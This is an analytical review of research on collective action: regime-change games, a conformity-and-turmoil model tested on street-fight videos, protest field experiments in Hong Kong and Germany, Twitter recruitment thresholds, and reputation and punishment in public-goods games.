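The regime with a strength of 0.80 survives because people are unsure what others will do, though it would have fallen if everyone had attacked. The same uncertainty brings down the regime with a strength of 0.60, which might have survived if everyone had known its strength, because nobody would have wanted to attack alone. So private errors about the facts don't always lower cooperation. They make the result depend on the cost of attacking, *c*, so protests are less likely to succeed when they are dangerous. If *c* is 0.9, only regimes weaker than 0.1 fall.

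The game leaves out free riding, however, because only people who attack receive the payoff of 1. A real opponent of the regime would benefit from its fall even if they stayed at home. The payoff must therefore stand for something that only participants get, such as pride or a share of the spoils, much as Kuran's revolutionaries join for their reputation and conscience.

### Mistaken beliefs and mistaken actions

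In a global game, people misjudge the facts but choose sensibly given what they believe. In Bruggeman's conformity model, people see their neighbours correctly but sometimes act against their own rule. Both kinds of noise can favour the risk-dominant option. However, tiny errors of belief are enough to determine whether a regime falls, whereas a little turmoil in the conformity model leaves a large group of defectors almost unchanged.

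Accidental participants also matter much less when everyone else acts strategically. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) includes partisans who attack regardless of what they have seen. If they make up a share *α* of the population, the dividing line moves from 1 − *c* to 1 − *c*(1 − *α*). A group in Bruggeman's model tips once about 4% of people would cooperate by accident, but in the regime-change game with *c* at 0.3, a 4% share of partisans would move the line only from 0.70 to 0.712. A few rioters acting at random would therefore bring down a regime only if it was already very close to falling.

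Calculating people may also respond to a failed attempt by giving up. In a model by Angeletos and colleagues, people can attack a regime repeatedly and receive new information over time. When the regime survives an attack, everyone learns that it isn't very weak, and there is always an equilibrium in which nobody attacks again. Another attack becomes possible only after people have received enough new information. This result is hard to reconcile with the growing crowds in Leipzig, unless the marchers were learning mainly about one another or about the police.

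In all these games, people know the odds they face, or at least how accurate their information is. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) considers players who don't know how reliable their signals are and judge each option by its worst possible outcome. In its example of an investment that pays only if others invest too, such a player takes the safe option of not investing. Protesters who judged their options this way, instead of copying their neighbours, would stay at home. Protesters who copied their neighbours would also stay at home if nobody had acted yet, so the two rules lead to different behaviour only once some neighbours have joined.

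### Protesting without knowing what comes next

In the regime-change game, people know what success is worth, but real revolutionaries often don't, since the next government may be worse. In *Collective Action with Uncertain Payoffs*, Shadmehr and Bernhardt (2011) modelled citizens who each have only private information about whether a revolution would leave them better off. Each citizen must estimate the benefit and predict what the others will do.

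They found conditions under which less accurate information about the value of revolution makes revolt more likely. Suppose people start out expecting a new government to be better. Vague information would not change that expectation, while accurate information would sometimes discourage them from revolting. The result is similar to Bruggeman's claim that uncertainty can help cooperation, but it does not depend on conformity or accidents.

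In this model, a citizen who is too willing to revolt also reduces others' incentive to revolt, presumably because someone who would revolt on the slightest evidence gives little indication that revolution is worthwhile. Public signals from other citizens can likewise make revolt less likely. A conformist, by contrast, becomes more willing to join each time a neighbour does, whatever that neighbour's reasons.

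### Do the experiments contradict the conformity account?

The collapse in Barrett and Dannenberg's groups is consistent with uncertainty raising cooperation in the standard public-goods game, because uncertainty could weaken whichever incentive people have. With a known target, their students had good reason to contribute, and uncertainty took that reason away. In the standard game, the incentive is to free ride, so weakening it could increase contributions.

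The studies with uncertain returns are harder to dismiss because they used the standard game. If uncertainty weakened the incentive to free ride, contributions should have risen, but they mostly fell. The participants may not have been uncertain enough, though, if contributing lost money at every return the experimenters told them was possible.

The experiments also leave out much of what Bruggeman describes. The students in Magdeburg had written instructions with examples, knew how the payments worked and had time to think. They sat at computers, in no physical danger, with people they had no particular reason to care about. Barrett and Dannenberg's students couldn't see anyone's contribution before making their own. Those in the ten-round experiment could, and appeared to follow one another, but they started by contributing nearly half the maximum. The experiments therefore don't test whether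 a group can tip into cooperation when everybody starts by defecting.

The results count against any general claim that uncertainty promotes cooperation. The conformity model's prediction is narrower and applies only to uncertainty combined with agitation in a group that already leans towards cooperating.

An experiment could test that combination with the standard game, set up so that defecting always gives the higher payoff. Everyone would start as a defector, see the choices of about ten neighbours and be able to switch at any time. The researchers would tell half of the groups the value of *r*, and tell the other half only that it lay in a range that included values at which contributing would give the higher payoff. They would also agitate half of the groups in each condition, for example with loud noise and physical exertion, and measure heart rates to check that this had worked.

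Before the groups play freely, the researchers would show each player real choices by earlier players, selected so that none, some or all of the neighbours were cooperating. If people who don't know *r* conform as Bruggeman expects, they should respond to these choices more strongly than people who know *r*. They should also become more likely than not to cooperate once about a third of their neighbours have. If people who don't know *r* instead prepare for the worst, they should mostly defect even when several neighbours cooperate.

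If agitation really is noise, it should produce more cooperators among people who see only defectors, and more defectors among people who see only cooperators. If it increased cooperation in both groups, it would be motivating people rather than making them act by accident. If it had no effect on people who see only defectors, turmoil could not start the process.

The groups left to run freely would then show whether agitation and ignorance of *r* together lead to cascades that neither produces alone. Ten groups per version would be too few, judging by the uncertain comparisons in Magdeburg. Recruiting half the groups from supporters of a single football club would also help show whether solidarity makes a difference.

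## Tests in street fights, protests and the laboratory

Bruggeman, Weenink and Mak tested the conformity model on videos of street fights, where people are agitated, have no time to deliberate and may get hurt. The public good for each side is victory or, failing that, avoiding humiliation. Whoever throws the first punch takes the greatest risk. The study, once titled *Intergroup violence in bursts or fizzles*, first appeared in 2021, and its twelfth version appeared in 2026.

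### The one-third limit

In most fights, some members of a group don't take part. They may be frightened, disapprove of violence, be trying to calm people down or be held back by somebody. The model treats these non-fighters as people who defect whatever their neighbours do. If a group has too many of them, turmoil can't tip it into fighting.

The limit follows from each person's threshold, *D*/(*C* + *D*). Let *p* be the share of non-fighters, and suppose turmoil is so strong that everyone else chooses at random. Half of the others then fight, which is (1 − *p*)/2 of the whole group. If that share is above the threshold, people see enough fighting to lean towards joining. If it is below, they lean towards staying out. The two tendencies balance when

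(1 − *p*)/2 = *D*/(*C* + *D*)

which gives

*p* = (*C* − *D*)/(*C* + *D*) = *S*₀/Δ

With *C* = 1 and *D* = ½, *p* is one third. A third of the group never fights, and half of the remaining two thirds is another third, which is exactly the threshold. In the paper's version of the argument, non-fighters reduce the group's lean towards cooperation from *S*₀ to *S*₀ − *p*Δ, which reaches zero at the same point.

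Solving the mean-field equation for several values of *p* shows what non-fighters do to a very large group before it reaches the limit.

| Share of non-fighters | 0% | 20% | 30% | Over 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical turmoil | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.33 | none |
| Share fighting just before the tip | 12% | 16% | 21% | no tip |
| Share fighting just after the tip | over 99% | 78% | 61% | no tip |

Above the limit, more turmoil brings in more fighters only gradually. The limit applies to how a fight starts. If 40% of a group were non-fighters and the other 60% had somehow begun fighting, each fighter would still see more than enough others fighting to carry on.

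### What the videos showed

Bruggeman, Weenink and Mak searched YouTube, LiveLeak and WorldStarHipHop for "brawl", "street fight" and "assault". They kept 42 clips, the longest nearly five minutes, and left out ambushes and fights that looked prearranged. They and their assistants played the clips many times at half speed and recorded what each of 406 people was doing from moment to moment. In 25 of the fights, one side was a single person, who can't act collectively, so 59 groups remained, with an average of 3.6 members.

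An outbreak counted as a burst if at least half of the group, or both members of a pair, started fighting within about two seconds of the first person. Of the groups, 23 had a burst. In another 15, two or more people fought, but they were too slow or too few to qualify. In the remaining 21, at most one person fought.

On average, 19% of members were non-fighters in groups with a burst, compared with 49% in groups without one. The predicted limit falls between these averages and classifies 45 of the 59 groups correctly.

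Ten of the 14 groups the model gets wrong had few enough non-fighters for a burst but started slowly. (The figure in the paper's text is eleven, but its table of groups has ten.) Some had to get out of a car or up from their seats on a train. In one fight, an opponent fell into thick bushes, where only one attacker at a time could reach him. The researchers attribute the slow starts to these circumstances, not to a fault in the model, and suggest that the two-second limit may be too strict. The other four groups had a burst despite having too many non-fighters, perhaps because some of their members were unusually keen to fight.

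They also tested a rival explanation, that moving in step makes people feel united and readier to take risks for one another. Group members had moved in step at some point before 21 of the 23 bursts. But members of 18 of the 21 groups that never fought collectively had also moved in step, for about as long, though some of that movement was only bluster.

### How much the definitions decide

The prediction is bound to be right about many of these groups. A pair with one non-fighter can't have a burst, because a burst requires both of them to fight, and 24 of the 59 groups are pairs. A larger group can't have one either if more than half of its members stay out. Sorting the groups in the paper's table by whether a burst was possible gives this:

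| Non-fighters in the group | Groups | Bursts |
|---|---|---|
| One third or fewer, so the model allows a burst | 29 | 19 |
| More than a third, but few enough for a burst by definition | 5 | 4 |
| Too many for a burst by definition | 25 | 0 |

(The middle row includes a group of 14. Two of its members had disappeared from view before the violence began, and six of the other twelve fought.)

Of the groups in which the model ruled out a burst, only the five in the middle row could have had one, and four of them did. Five groups are far too few to refute the model, but the study's apparent success in predicting where bursts won't happen comes entirely from the one middle-row group without a burst and the bottom row, where no burst was possible.

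The 38 groups in which at least two people fought provide a fairer comparison. Non-fighters made up 19% of the groups with a burst and 31% of those without, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time. The one-third rule correctly classifies 24 of these groups, one more than guessing "burst" every time.

In the model, a non-fighter would stay out even if everyone else joined. In the videos, the category includes anyone who remained passive while others fought, and some of these people may have been conditional cooperators who had not yet seen enough others join. If so, the share of non-fighters partly measures how far the fight spread, which is the outcome it is supposed to predict.

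The limit of one third also depends on *D*, which nobody measured. Bruggeman, Weenink and Mak chose ½, which they call a reasonable first approximation, because it is midway between 0, where the dilemma disappears, and 1, where cooperating is worth no more than defecting. Nearby values fit the videos almost as well. A *D* of 0.6 would put the limit at 25% and produce 16 errors instead of 14, while a *D* of 0.43 would put it at 40% and produce 15.

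### Turmoil and group size in the videos

The researchers measured turmoil by adding up the seconds each opponent spent threatening, approaching, stumbling or hitting. Two people making threats for three seconds add six seconds to the total. The researchers stopped counting when participation in the violence peaked.

By this measure, the groups that experienced the most turmoil were the least likely to fight together. Average turmoil was 14.5 before a burst and 16.6 in the slower collective fights, but 65 in the groups where at most one person fought. Long stand-offs have high totals because the count continues throughout, so the figures don't show that turmoil prevents fighting. They also can't show that a group starts fighting together when turmoil reaches a critical level. The researchers accept that they can't establish cause, and that critical turmoil differs from case to case.

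They report support for the prediction that small groups need less turmoil, citing a correlation of 0.53 between group size and turmoil among the 23 bursts. But without the group of 14, the correlation falls to 0.14.

Searching for videos of fights also left out nearly every confrontation that ended peacefully, so the sample could not show whether turmoil usually ends without violence. Bruggeman, Weenink and Mak acknowledge this limitation and add that many recordings begin after the trouble has started and miss some of what follows.

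Their checks on the coding are somewhat reassuring. When they simulated a 10% chance of each of several coding mistakes, the difference between bursts and other outbreaks remained. Three students who didn't know the theory recoded 37 of the videos and agreed fairly well with the original coding, best on who belonged to which group and least well on who had fought. By the students' coding, non-fighters made up 18% of groups with a burst and 33% of the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, the number of non-fighters in this comparison was the group's size minus the largest number who fought, so the predictor and outcome still overlap.

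One could avoid this problem by finding out who is willing to fight before a conflict starts, then observing how the rest behave. The researchers propose staging conflicts in virtual reality, which would also let them control the level of turmoil without anyone getting hurt.

Unwilling participants seem to restrain violence in larger events too. Hobbs and Onursal (2025), in *The Dynamics of Protest Radicalization*, argue that more radical participants become less willing to escalate when a protest includes enough moderates, and report support for this in data on mass protests. But the participants they describe differ in how much loss and risk they will tolerate, so a similar pattern can arise among people who weigh the consequences.

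### Hong Kong, where expecting a crowd kept people at home

The videos show who joined a fight but not why. Researchers can get closer to the reasons with field experiments, in which they change what people believe about others and then record who turns up. Economists call decisions to join strategic complements if expecting more people to join makes a person more willing to do so, and strategic substitutes if it makes them less willing. Threshold models of protest assume that the decisions are complements, whereas Olson's free riders would treat them as substitutes, at least where one more person can still make a difference.

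Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, studied the march that Hong Kong's democrats held every 1 July. A week before the 2016 march, they asked university students whether they planned to go and how many others in the study they thought planned to. About 17% planned to go. The day before the march, the researchers told this figure to a randomly chosen two thirds of the 1,234 students in the experiment. Those who had guessed too low then raised their estimates of turnout, and those who had guessed too high lowered them. Two weeks after the march, all the students reported whether they had gone.

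The published percentages correspond to these numbers of marchers:

| Original guess | Heard the true figure | Did not hear it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 8 of 585 marched (1.4%) | 10 of 288 marched (3.5%) |
| Above 17% | 18 of 248 marched (7.3%) | 1 of 113 marched (0.9%) |

Students who learned that more people planned to go than they had guessed were less likely to march, and those who learned that fewer did were more likely to. Cantoni and colleagues concluded that the decisions were strategic substitutes. The evidence is weaker for students who had guessed too low, because the difference in that group was significant only at the 10% level. Only 37 students marched, so a few different decisions could have changed the size of either effect considerably.

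If the figure had made the movement seem more popular, or suggested that the researchers approved of marching, a higher number should have brought more students out, so neither effect explains the result. Students probably didn't lie about having marched, since they seemed willing to admit to most sensitive opinions. Support for Hong Kong's independence was about the same whether the researchers asked directly or used a method that hid individual answers. The method could detect caution, because support for violence was much higher when answers were hidden.

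Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons for the result. Turnout is a public good, so people who expect a large crowd can leave protesting to others. Students also thought a crackdown was more likely at a large protest. And attending a small march may be a better way to show friends one's commitment. The third reason is a selective incentive that shrinks as the crowd grows, unlike the rewards in Kuran's model.

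Conformity would not have predicted these results. A figure of 17% meant that most other students were staying at home, so a strict conformist would have stayed at home too, whether they had expected 8% or 28%. Students who had expected 28% had even less reason to go after hearing the lower figure, yet they marched more. However, Bruggeman expects conformity under different conditions. This march was an annual event that everyone had weeks to think about, and students received a percentage by survey instead of seeing people set off.

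### Whether the students reported what they expected

Canen and Chakraborty (2022), in *Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation*, argue that the Hong Kong result may still be consistent with strategic complements. Students earned a bonus if their guess came within two percentage points of the truth, so their best strategy was to report the turnout they thought most likely. But someone who weighs the pros and cons of protesting responds to the average of all the turnouts they think possible, which can differ from the most likely one.

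In Canen and Chakraborty's example, a student thinks a turnout of about 14% is most likely but that it could be much higher, so the average turnout they expect is about 27%. Learning that the true figure is 17% raises the student's best guess but lowers the average. If the student then stays at home, they do so expecting a smaller crowd on average, but their best guess makes it look as though expecting a bigger crowd put them off. Canen and Chakraborty fitted distributions of this kind to the Hong Kong data and estimated that for over a third of the students, the average would have moved in the opposite direction to the reported guess.

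The argument applies better to students who guessed too low than to those who guessed too high. With beliefs shaped like those in the example, someone whose most likely figure is 25% has an average above 25%, so hearing "17%" lowers both the most likely figure and the average. Students who had guessed too high therefore expected a smaller crowd by either measure, and more of them marched. The objection weakens the less certain half of the result but leaves the stronger half largely intact, unless beliefs had a more unusual shape. Cantoni and colleagues had noted that their bonus rewarded the most likely value, and that this equals the average only if beliefs are symmetric with a single peak.

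### Other protests, other answers

A German experiment had a similar result to the Hong Kong one. In *Free-Riding for Future*, Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021) followed 1,510 adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne before and after the global climate strike of 20 September 2019. Two weeks before the strike, they expected on average that 25% of the sample would take part, and 11% did. The researchers gave some of them information that changed their beliefs, and estimated that expecting one percentage point more participation made a person 0.67 percentage points less likely to go. That is a large effect when so few people went, and it can only hold for fairly small changes in belief.

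Jarke-Neuert and colleagues didn't pay for accurate guesses, partly because the survey company relied on a code of honour with its respondents. Canen and Chakraborty object that without such payments, nobody can tell whether people reported an average, the most likely figure or something else. They raise the same objection to an experiment on protests in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019, where supporters of the German right-wing party AfD faced left-leaning counter-protesters.

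In that experiment, likely protesters saw either a high or a low expert forecast of turnout for each side. A high forecast for their own side made right-wing supporters less willing to attend, by about 0.15 standard deviations, and left-wing supporters more willing, by about 0.17. The forecast for the opposing side had no detectable effect on either group. Photographs that participants sent from the Berlin protest confirmed the result for the left. The left-wing supporters had closer ties to their movement, enjoyed its protests more and had the wider public's approval, so a bigger crowd may have offered them more company and praise. If so, the same people could respond differently to different protests.

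What people give up or risk by acting probably matters as well. *Activating Change* reports an online experiment with nearly 2,000 Indian men on fraud in the health sector during the COVID-19 pandemic. Giving them information about the problem and correcting their low estimates of how many others were willing to act led more of them to sign a petition, but had no effect on donations. Signing a petition involves almost no sacrifice or risk, so this is weak evidence that people will follow others into something dangerous.

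Evidence that participation spreads is more common in studies that observe people without changing their beliefs. Cantoni and colleagues cite research finding that Chilean students were more likely to protest when their peers did, and that social media in Russia and mobile phones in Africa increased turnout. These effects combine several influences, since people may learn from friends or phones where and when to go as well as how many others are going. Baule's 2025 dissertation, *Rational Dissent*, finds that one person's participation in American protests spreads to others in their network. But people in the same network tend to be alike, so it is hard to separate influence from shared views.

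Attending one protest can also make people more likely to attend another without changing their political views. *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that gave randomly chosen Hong Kong students an indirect financial incentive to attend a march. These students were more likely to march again a year later, although their political beliefs and preferences had not changed. Habit or new friendships could explain this. A regular march may therefore grow partly because earlier marchers return, and turnout figures alone can't distinguish this from a threshold cascade.

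A recent study also bears on Lohmann's idea that large crowds are informative. In *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders*, Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) told people during a German election campaign how many had attended major climate demonstrations. Learning the turnout made the movement seem more effective to them but did not change their views on the environment or how they intended to vote. Crowds in East Germany could reveal opinions that people had been hiding, but German voters in the 2020s had much less reason to hide theirs.

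*The Dynamics of Collective Action* (Baumert, 2026) describes a registered plan to repeat the Hong Kong experiment with about 3,000 university students in Nairobi, if protests occur during the study. Some students will learn how many of their peers intend to take part, and some will learn what their peers think of protesters. Varying the two separately should help show whether people care about the size of the crowd or about what others will think of them. The study also aims to identify who moves early and who follows.

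Cantoni and colleagues expect free riding to be most common in long-running movements under partly democratic governments. They expect people to be more likely to join because others do when a single confrontation will end in defeat for either the dictator or the movement. This would explain why the experiments disagree, and why threshold models might still fit a revolution. But researchers can hardly survey people a week before a revolt that nobody expects, so the field experiments cover the protests where free riding is most likely.

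### Thresholds on Spanish Twitter

Researchers can use online records to see what others had done when a person joined. In 2011, González-Bailón, Borge-Holthoefer, Rivero and Moreno published *The Dynamics of Protest Recruitment through an Online Network*, a study of the demonstrations and protest camps that spread across Spain that May. They tracked about 87,000 Twitter users for a month. They took each user's threshold to be the share of accounts the user followed that had already posted about the protests when the user first did.

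The thresholds varied widely, with clusters near zero and one half. Users near zero posted when almost nobody they followed had, much like Granovetter's instigators. Those near one half look more like people who follow the majority. Users with higher thresholds also tended to join after several accounts they followed had become active within a short time, as one would expect if people respond to repeated prompting.

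The spread of thresholds is closer to Granovetter's model than to the simplest form of Bruggeman's, in which everyone has a threshold of one third. However, noise would make even people with the same threshold join at different points, so the distribution doesn't rule out Bruggeman's version. Some of the concentration at one half may also arise because some people follow few accounts. Someone who follows two, for example, can only have a measured threshold of 0, ½ or 1.

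This is a more direct measure of thresholds than the order in which people joined, because it accounts for whom each user could see. But it still relies on behaviour observed after the fact. A user may have decided to join when 10% of their contacts had posted and not opened Twitter again until the figure was 50%. The camps were also in the news, and a dramatic report could have prompted many people to post at once, just as a shower makes people put up umbrellas in Granovetter's example. Posting is also much less risky than going to a square, so someone's threshold for one may be a poor guide to their threshold for the other.

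### Random bots and committed minorities

Laboratory experiments can show more clearly how noise affects a group. Bruggeman, Weenink and Mak cite Shirado and Christakis's 2017 paper, *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, as evidence that noise can help a group escape a poor outcome. The experiment used 230 online games, each played on a network of 20 positions. Players could see only the positions connected to their own. They each chose one of three colours and could change it at any time. The group succeeded if, within five minutes, no two connected players had the same colour.

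A group can get stuck when a few clashes remain and nobody can remove one without creating another, so somebody may have to make things temporarily worse to solve the problem. In some games, three of the 20 players were bots, computer programs that usually picked the colour with the fewest clashes but sometimes picked at random. When bots in central positions chose at random 10% of the time, the median time to a solution fell from about 232 seconds to 103. Bots that never chose at random, or did so 30% of the time, did not bring this improvement. The benefit was greatest when the colouring problem was hard.

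This supports the idea that a little noise helps a group leave a state it is stuck in, while too much stops it from settling. It doesn't support conformity, because players had to choose colours that differed from their neighbours'. The noise also came from a few well-placed programs, whereas turmoil makes everyone more erratic at once.

Centola, Becker, Brackbill and Baronchelli tested deliberate departures from the majority in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). In ten online groups of 20 to 30 people, players in changing pairs tried to give the same name to a picture of a face. They earned money when the names matched and lost some when they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced a minority of their own players, who always used the same alternative name.

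Minorities of less than about a quarter failed to change the convention, while those of a quarter or more usually succeeded. This is good evidence that a critical mass well below half can overturn an established behaviour, and that a small increase in its size can make a large difference. The experiment doesn't show whether accidental cooperation would have the same effect, because the researchers' players never gave up, whereas accidental cooperators usually go back to defecting.

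The figure of a quarter also does not confirm his choice of scores, because one could fit a wide range of results by choosing the level of noise. No name was better than another, so the fair comparison sets *C* and *D* both to ¾, which keeps their total the same as before. With those scores, the mean-field formula gives a required committed minority of 28% of a very large group at a noise level of 0.15, 25% at 0.18 and 19% at 0.25.

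### Why coordination is easier

Shirado and Christakis's players all wanted the same thing, and once the colours fitted, nobody could gain by changing theirs. In the naming game, a player does best to use whichever name their next partner is likely to use, so the old name stops being the best choice once more than half of the others have abandoned it. Each player who switches makes switching more attractive to the rest, and after the group has switched, the new name is as stable as the old one was.

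In the standard public-goods game, which models a free-rider problem, players who contribute out of commitment or by accident do not change how much others gain by defecting. Anyone who follows their example does so to match them or to conform, and could still earn more by stopping.

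## Reputation, punishment and reward compared with conformity

Reputation, punishment and reward reduce the free rider's advantage, which conformity leaves in place. Even a selfish person will contribute if they would lose more from withheld help, fines or missed rewards than they would save by not contributing. These incentives can also keep people contributing long after the excitement has passed.

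### Helping people with good records

Two neighbours who meet often can take turns helping each other. In a larger community, the person who receives help may never be able to repay it, but someone else who hears about it may later help the helper. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity.

Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, review a simple model of it. People meet in pairs, never the same pair twice, and one of them can pay a cost *c* to give the other a larger benefit *b*. Suppose that almost everyone helps unless they know that the other person has refused to help someone, and let *q* be the chance that they know the other person's record. Someone who helps ends up with *b* − *c* after one turn in each role. A free rider pays nothing and receives *b* only from people who don't know their record, which comes to (1 − *q*)*b* on average. Helping pays better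 if *b* − *c* is greater than (1 − *q*)*b*, or

*q* > *c*/*b*

*Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) introduced this condition. If help takes 1 unit from the helper and gives the recipient 4, helping earns more than free riding only when people know each other's records more than 25% of the time. A helper then earns 3, while a free rider earns 3.6 if people know 10% of records and 2 if they know half. Nearly everyone's record may be common knowledge in a village, but in a crowd of strangers perhaps one person in fifty would recognise a shirker later, so help would have to give the recipient more than fifty times what it takes from the helper.

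People also need to know why somebody refused to help. If every refusal damages a person's reputation, anyone who turns away a free rider is penalized later. A better rule excuses refusing people who deserved to be refused, but then an observer must also know the record of the person who asked for help, and to judge that record, the records of the people they refused, and so on. Nowak and Sigmund describe an analysis by Ohtsuki and Iwasa of 4,096 strategies, each combining a way of judging people with a way of treating them. Only eight, the "leading eight", kept cooperation going and resisted invasion by other strategies. All eight distinguish justified from unjustified refusals.

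Reputation can support public goods too. In an experiment that Nowak and Sigmund review, players alternated between a public-goods game and a game of helping one another. They gave more help to people who had contributed a lot to the public good, and contributions did not decline from round to round as they usually do.

The leading eight strategies are stable when everyone agrees about who is good and who is bad. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) models people who form their own opinions and make mistakes. In that model, most of the eight failed to evolve, and the others could not sustain full cooperation.

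A mistake about one person can damage the reputations of others. Suppose Ben refuses to help Carl, who is a free rider. Dora approves, but Emma wrongly believes that Carl is a decent man, so she thinks badly of Ben. If Dora later helps Ben, Emma may think badly of her too, because some of the eight norms condemn helping a bad person.

*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* reports that cooperation can survive such errors if people judge one another on a finer scale than "good" or "bad", presumably because one wrong observation then matters less. Errors still restrict which norms will work. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, worked out exactly which norms are stable when people make various kinds of errors, and their analysis includes norms that call for costly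 punishment.

### Paying to punish

The best-known evidence on punishment comes from two experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), groups of four played the game that Fischbacher and colleagues later used. They played ten ordinary rounds and ten in which they could pay to reduce another player's income after seeing what each of the others had given. In groups that stayed together, 53% of players gave nothing in the last ordinary round, while 82.5% gave everything in the last round with punishment.

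Players in fixed groups might punish to secure higher contributions later. *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002) removed that motive by ensuring that none of its 240 students met the same person twice. Each unit of money spent on punishment cost the target three. In the last of six rounds without punishment, 59% gave nothing. In the last of six rounds with it, 39% gave all 20 units and 78% gave at least 15. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger at free riders.

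The other three players in this game can deter a selfish player by spending only four units between them, which cancels the 12 units that player gains by keeping all 20 (0.6 for each unit). But each of the three would rather the other two paid. People who contribute to the public good but leave the punishing to others are called second-order free riders, and they earn more than the punishers. Punishing them doesn't solve the problem, because that also costs the punisher, and each player would again rather leave it to others.

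Rewards have the same problem, and they require more resources than punishments when they succeed. If 95 people in a group of 100 contribute, somebody has to provide 95 rewards, compared with only five punishments.

In Benjamin and Sarkar's Ising version of the two-person public-goods game, both punishment and reward push players towards contributing. A fine of *p* on defectors changes this push from (*r* − 2)/4 to (*r* − 2 + 2*p*)/4. With *r* = 1.5 and a noise level of 0.1, a fine of half a contribution raises the share of contributors from 8% to 92%. The players' influence on each other remains zero, so a fine that everyone expects works on each person separately, without anyone having to wait for others to join.

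Panchanathan and Boyd (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, offer a way to avoid the question of who bears the burden of punishing. In their model, people first decide whether to contribute to a public good. They then enter a long period of mutual aid. In each round, a randomly chosen member needs help and all the others can give it. "Shunners" contribute to the public good and refuse to help anyone who did not. This punishment leaves shunners better off, since they keep what they would have given in help, and it doesn't hurt their reputations, because the community regards the refusal as justified.

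When shunners are common, free riders can't invade if the cost of contributing is less than

[(*n* − 1)/*n*] × [(1 − *e*)/(1 − *w*)] × (*b* − *c*)(1 − *we*)

where *n* is the size of the group, *e* is the chance that someone fails to help by mistake, and *w* is the chance that mutual aid continues for another round. In one of their examples, *n* is 100, *e* is 0.05, *w* is 0.95, *b* is 2 and *c* is 1. The expression comes to 17.9, well above the contribution of 5. With the other values unchanged, mutual aid would have to last about six rounds on average to make the contribution worthwhile. Passers-by who will never need one another again fall far short of that.

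The model also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's history. *Human cooperation*, a reply in *Nature*, objected that the model leaves out second-order free riders, in this case people who accept aid without giving any. Under the model's rules, such people would lose their good standing the first time they refused to help a deserving member, but only because everyone would know about the refusal.

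Shunning is also hard to start. In a population that already practises mutual aid but doesn't connect it with the public good, the first shunners refuse to help their neighbours, who then refuse to help them. If a contribution of 1 unit produces 10 for the group and is followed by an average of ten rounds of mutual aid, Panchanathan and Boyd's approximate condition implies that rare shunners spread only if they can expect more than a quarter of their own group to be shunners too. Longer periods of mutual aid raise this fraction, because shunners then have more help to lose.

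### Punishing the wrong people

Fehr and Gächter's players saw exactly what everyone had contributed. Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment*, made the records unreliable. Groups of three played for 50 rounds, and each time a player contributed, there was a 10% chance that the others would see a defection instead. If all three contribute, at least one of them looks like a free rider in 27% of rounds.

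When records were accurate, stronger punishment left players better off on average, after subtracting its costs. When records were unreliable, ordinary punishment left players worse off than if they had been unable to punish, even in the long run. Much more severe punishment raised cooperation just enough to offset its costs, leaving players about as well off as they would have been without it. Even fairly small errors can therefore cancel the benefits of punishment, and a confused crowd is likely to make more errors.

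Group members can improve their information by monitoring one another, which takes time and effort. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, studied 49 groups in Ethiopia that managed forests together. They used an experimental game to identify conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do, asked members how much time they spent on patrol, and compared the results with the state of each group's forest. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests. Conditional cooperators also spent more time on patrol, which suggests that they are often the ones who check whether others contribute. The study connects behaviour in a game with a real public good, but it can't rule out that a well-managed forest makes people more cooperative.

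### The remedies side by side

The table compares reputation and incentives with turmoil-driven conformity as Bruggeman and his co-authors describe it.

| | Reputation | Punishment and reward | Conformity started by turmoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed | People's past behaviour and the reasons for it | Who has contributed | What one's neighbours are doing now |
| Time to set up | Long enough for people to acquire records | Long enough to agree on rules and make threats believable | Seconds in a fight, days in a revolt |
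| Running cost | Gossip and keeping track of people | Monitoring, plus the price of each punishment or reward | Nothing beyond the contributions |
| How long cooperation lasts | While people expect to need one another | While somebody enforces the rules | Until people succeed, tire, learn to free ride or meet intervention |
| Protection against free riders | Others refuse to help them | They lose money or status | None |
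| What makes it fail | Strangers, mistakes and conflicting opinions | Wrongful punishment, or nobody willing to pay | Too little turmoil, too many people who never join, or attention to payoffs |

Conformity needs far less information than reputation, punishment or reward. But Bruggeman and Sprik assume that people already identify with those who share their interest in the public good. Something must have created that bond, and the low information requirement in the table doesn't include whatever was needed to create it.

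The set-up times also need some qualification. Fehr and Gächter's strangers needed only a few minutes to start punishing, but the researchers had already provided the rules, the records and a safe way to impose fines. A crowd would have to supply all of these itself. Bruggeman, Weenink and Mak point to police, soldiers and firefighters as groups that prepare through training, so they can respond quickly and effectively without relying on accident.

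Mistakes about who is cooperating make reputation and punishment less effective, but they can help conformity get started. Suppose everyone is defecting, each person watches two others, and there is a 10% chance of mistaking any defector for a cooperator. Then 19% of people will think they see at least one cooperator. One out of two is above the usual threshold of one third, so these people will lean towards joining. The same error rate has less effect once everyone is cooperating, because only 1% will think both people they watch are defecting.

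Conformity does worst at protecting contributors. With a threshold of one third and no turmoil, conformists keep contributing until almost two thirds of the group are free riding. This makes cooperation robust, but it leaves conformists easy to exploit.

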